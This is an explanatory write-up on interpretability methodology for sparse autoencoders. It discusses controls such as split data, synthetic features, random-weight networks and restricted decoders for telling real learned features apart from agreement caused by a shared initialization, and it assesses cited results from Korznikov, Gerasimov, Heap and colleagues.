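A researcher can keep two data-seeded runs from sharing activations or centroids by splitting the data in half before initialization and taking each run's starting atoms from a different half. The split should be by document, because tokens from the same document have related contexts. All copies of a duplicated document should go into the same half.

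The two sets of starting atoms may still be similar, so this test also needs to measure their similarity before training. Random vectors with the same covariance as the activations are another control. Korznikov and colleagues made such vectors for some of their SAEs by estimating the covariance from 100,000 tokens, drawing from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scaling each vector to length 1. The vectors tend to point along the directions in which activations vary most, but none is a copy of an activation. If starts from separate sets of activations produced more agreement than these random vectors, the individual activations would be contributing something beyond their covariance.

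Two halves of one text collection share its peculiarities, such as standard legal phrases or website menus, so a feature learned by runs trained on separate halves may be specific to that collection. Training the runs on different collections would test this, but a feature could then fail to match because one collection rarely contains the text that activates it.

### Score each run against known features

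With artificial data, researchers can compare each run with the true features as well as with the other run. If an atom in each run has a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same true feature, both atoms are within about 18 degrees of it, so their cosine with each other is at least 0.8. Runs that recover the true features must therefore agree, but runs can also agree without recovering them.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active in each sample. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK atom. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%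 of the features.

When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure agreement between runs here, but two BatchTopK SAEs with a shared start could resemble each other while both missed most of the features. The missing features wouldn't be apparent from their reconstruction scores.

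Results on artificial data may not carry over to language models. TopK and BatchTopK gave almost opposite results on artificial data with equally common features, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods had about equally stable latents on GPT-2. Korznikov and colleagues also think the simplified data explains TopK's advantage. But TopK again recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with more structured correlations between features.

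### Repeat the procedure on a random network

A language model with random weights can serve as a control because it has the same architecture as the trained model and can process the same text, but hasn't learned anything. If independent SAE runs agree as well on the random model as on the trained one, their agreement isn't evidence of learned features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a sharp drop in stable latents on a randomly initialized GPT-2. The drop occurred across a wide range of cosine thresholds, so the usual cut-off of 0.7 doesn't explain it. Automatic explanations didn't reveal the difference, because latents from the random model could still get high scores.

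Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found similar explanation scores for SAEs on trained and random Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The random models had either their original random weights or new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then judged, from each description, whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. The scores for trained and random models often overlapped, although the gap was wider for the smaller models. Scores fell to near chance only when they replaced the token embeddings with fresh noise at every position, so that a token no longer had a consistent vector.

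Consistent embeddings probably explain why the random models scored well. The same word produces similar activations wherever it appears, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, but in random models most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens.

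It is less obvious why such simple latents don't recur between runs. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but each SAE had only 16,384 latents, so different runs may have represented different selections of tokens. In that case, the low agreement would mean only that the data didn't favour one selection over another, not that the latents were meaningless. The unstable latents in the trained GPT-2, which often respond to fragments of words, may have a similar explanation.

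A random model also differs from a trained one in the size and spread of its activations, which could also affect agreement. Weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones would be a closer control, but Heap and colleagues didn't measure agreement between runs.

The control can also test the effect of a shared start. If two runs with the same starting weights agree well on a random network and independent runs don't, the shared start is responsible for the difference.

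### Include SAEs that hardly leave their start

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs whose atoms could move only slightly or not at all. In one version, they froze the decoder at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they checked each atom after every training step, and if its cosine with its random start had fallen below 0.8, they moved it back to that limit. They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones that had the same starting weights, data order and settings.

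These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

| Decoder during training | Variance explained | Classifying text with one latent | Editing facts |
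|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Kept within cosine 0.8 of its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Kept within cosine 0.95 of its start | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen at random vectors with the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |

Automatic explanations scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one kept within 0.8 of its start. But across all models, layers and restricted versions, including some with a frozen encoder, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on classification in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they describe the restricted SAEs as matching fully trained ones.

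Two of the tests, classification and explanation, also provide little evidence about the decoder. Their scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was free to learn in all the SAEs in the table. The results show that these scores can't confirm that an atom points along a real feature.

The restricted atoms aren't purely random either. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the adjustments as vanishingly small. An atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, which may be enough for editing to work. Atoms in the fully frozen decoder can't turn, and that decoder did much worse at editing.

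Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure agreement between these restricted SAEs, but it would be a useful control. Suppose two of them start from the same initialization and every atom turns by the full 37 degrees. If the atoms turn in unrelated directions, matched atoms have a cosine of 0.64, and even a weak tendency to turn the same way raises it above 0.7. With independent initializations, two atoms that turned towards the same feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). At a threshold of 0.7, almost all latents could therefore count as shared when the initialization is the same and almost none when it is independent, even though the SAEs had learned equally much. Two frozen decoders with the same initialization would agree perfectly regardless of the data.

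Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves. Good scores on these tests therefore can't rule out that the runs agree because they shared a start.

### Is a repeatable choice good enough?

One could object that these tests are too strict. If several dictionaries describe the data equally well, it may be useful for everyone to choose the same one, just as geographers all measure longitude from Greenwich. A shared start could provide a similar convention for SAEs, so researchers could reuse descriptions of latents and compare results without matching dictionaries each time.

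This is a good argument for a common reference, but if everyone studies the same layer of the same model, publishing one trained SAE provides one more simply and gives perfect agreement. A shared start is more useful when people need new SAEs, for example after fine-tuning a model, and want each latent to remain comparable with an earlier one.

A dictionary chosen by convention can also support claims that don't depend on that choice, just as the distance between two cities doesn't depend on which meridian counts as zero. For example, if adding a direction to a model's activations reliably changes its answers, that remains true however someone found the direction.

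However, a convention can't show that the model uses those directions as separate units. Everyone could agree on three atoms in the evenly filled plane even though the data doesn't contain three features. Finding the same latent in a second run with the same start is weak confirmation, because the runs aren't independent. If no run from one start contains a latent for deception, a run from another start still might.

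A start that makes runs agree may also worsen reconstruction, as the shared centroids did on Pythia 160M. SAEs that agree less between seeds can also be more useful. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, SAEs trained on the model's own text generally agreed slightly less between seeds than those trained on web text, but they did best in 12 of 18 text-classification comparisons.

Researchers can add a requirement that makes fewer dictionaries equally good, instead of fixing the start. Gerasimov and colleagues tested HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The stable share on GPT-2 rose from 52% to 72%, while explained variance fell from 89.2% to 87.6%. These runs had independent starts, so the higher agreement didn't come from a shared start. It still depends partly on the added requirement, but people can debate whether that requirement is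 reasonable, while nobody has a reason to prefer one random seed over another.
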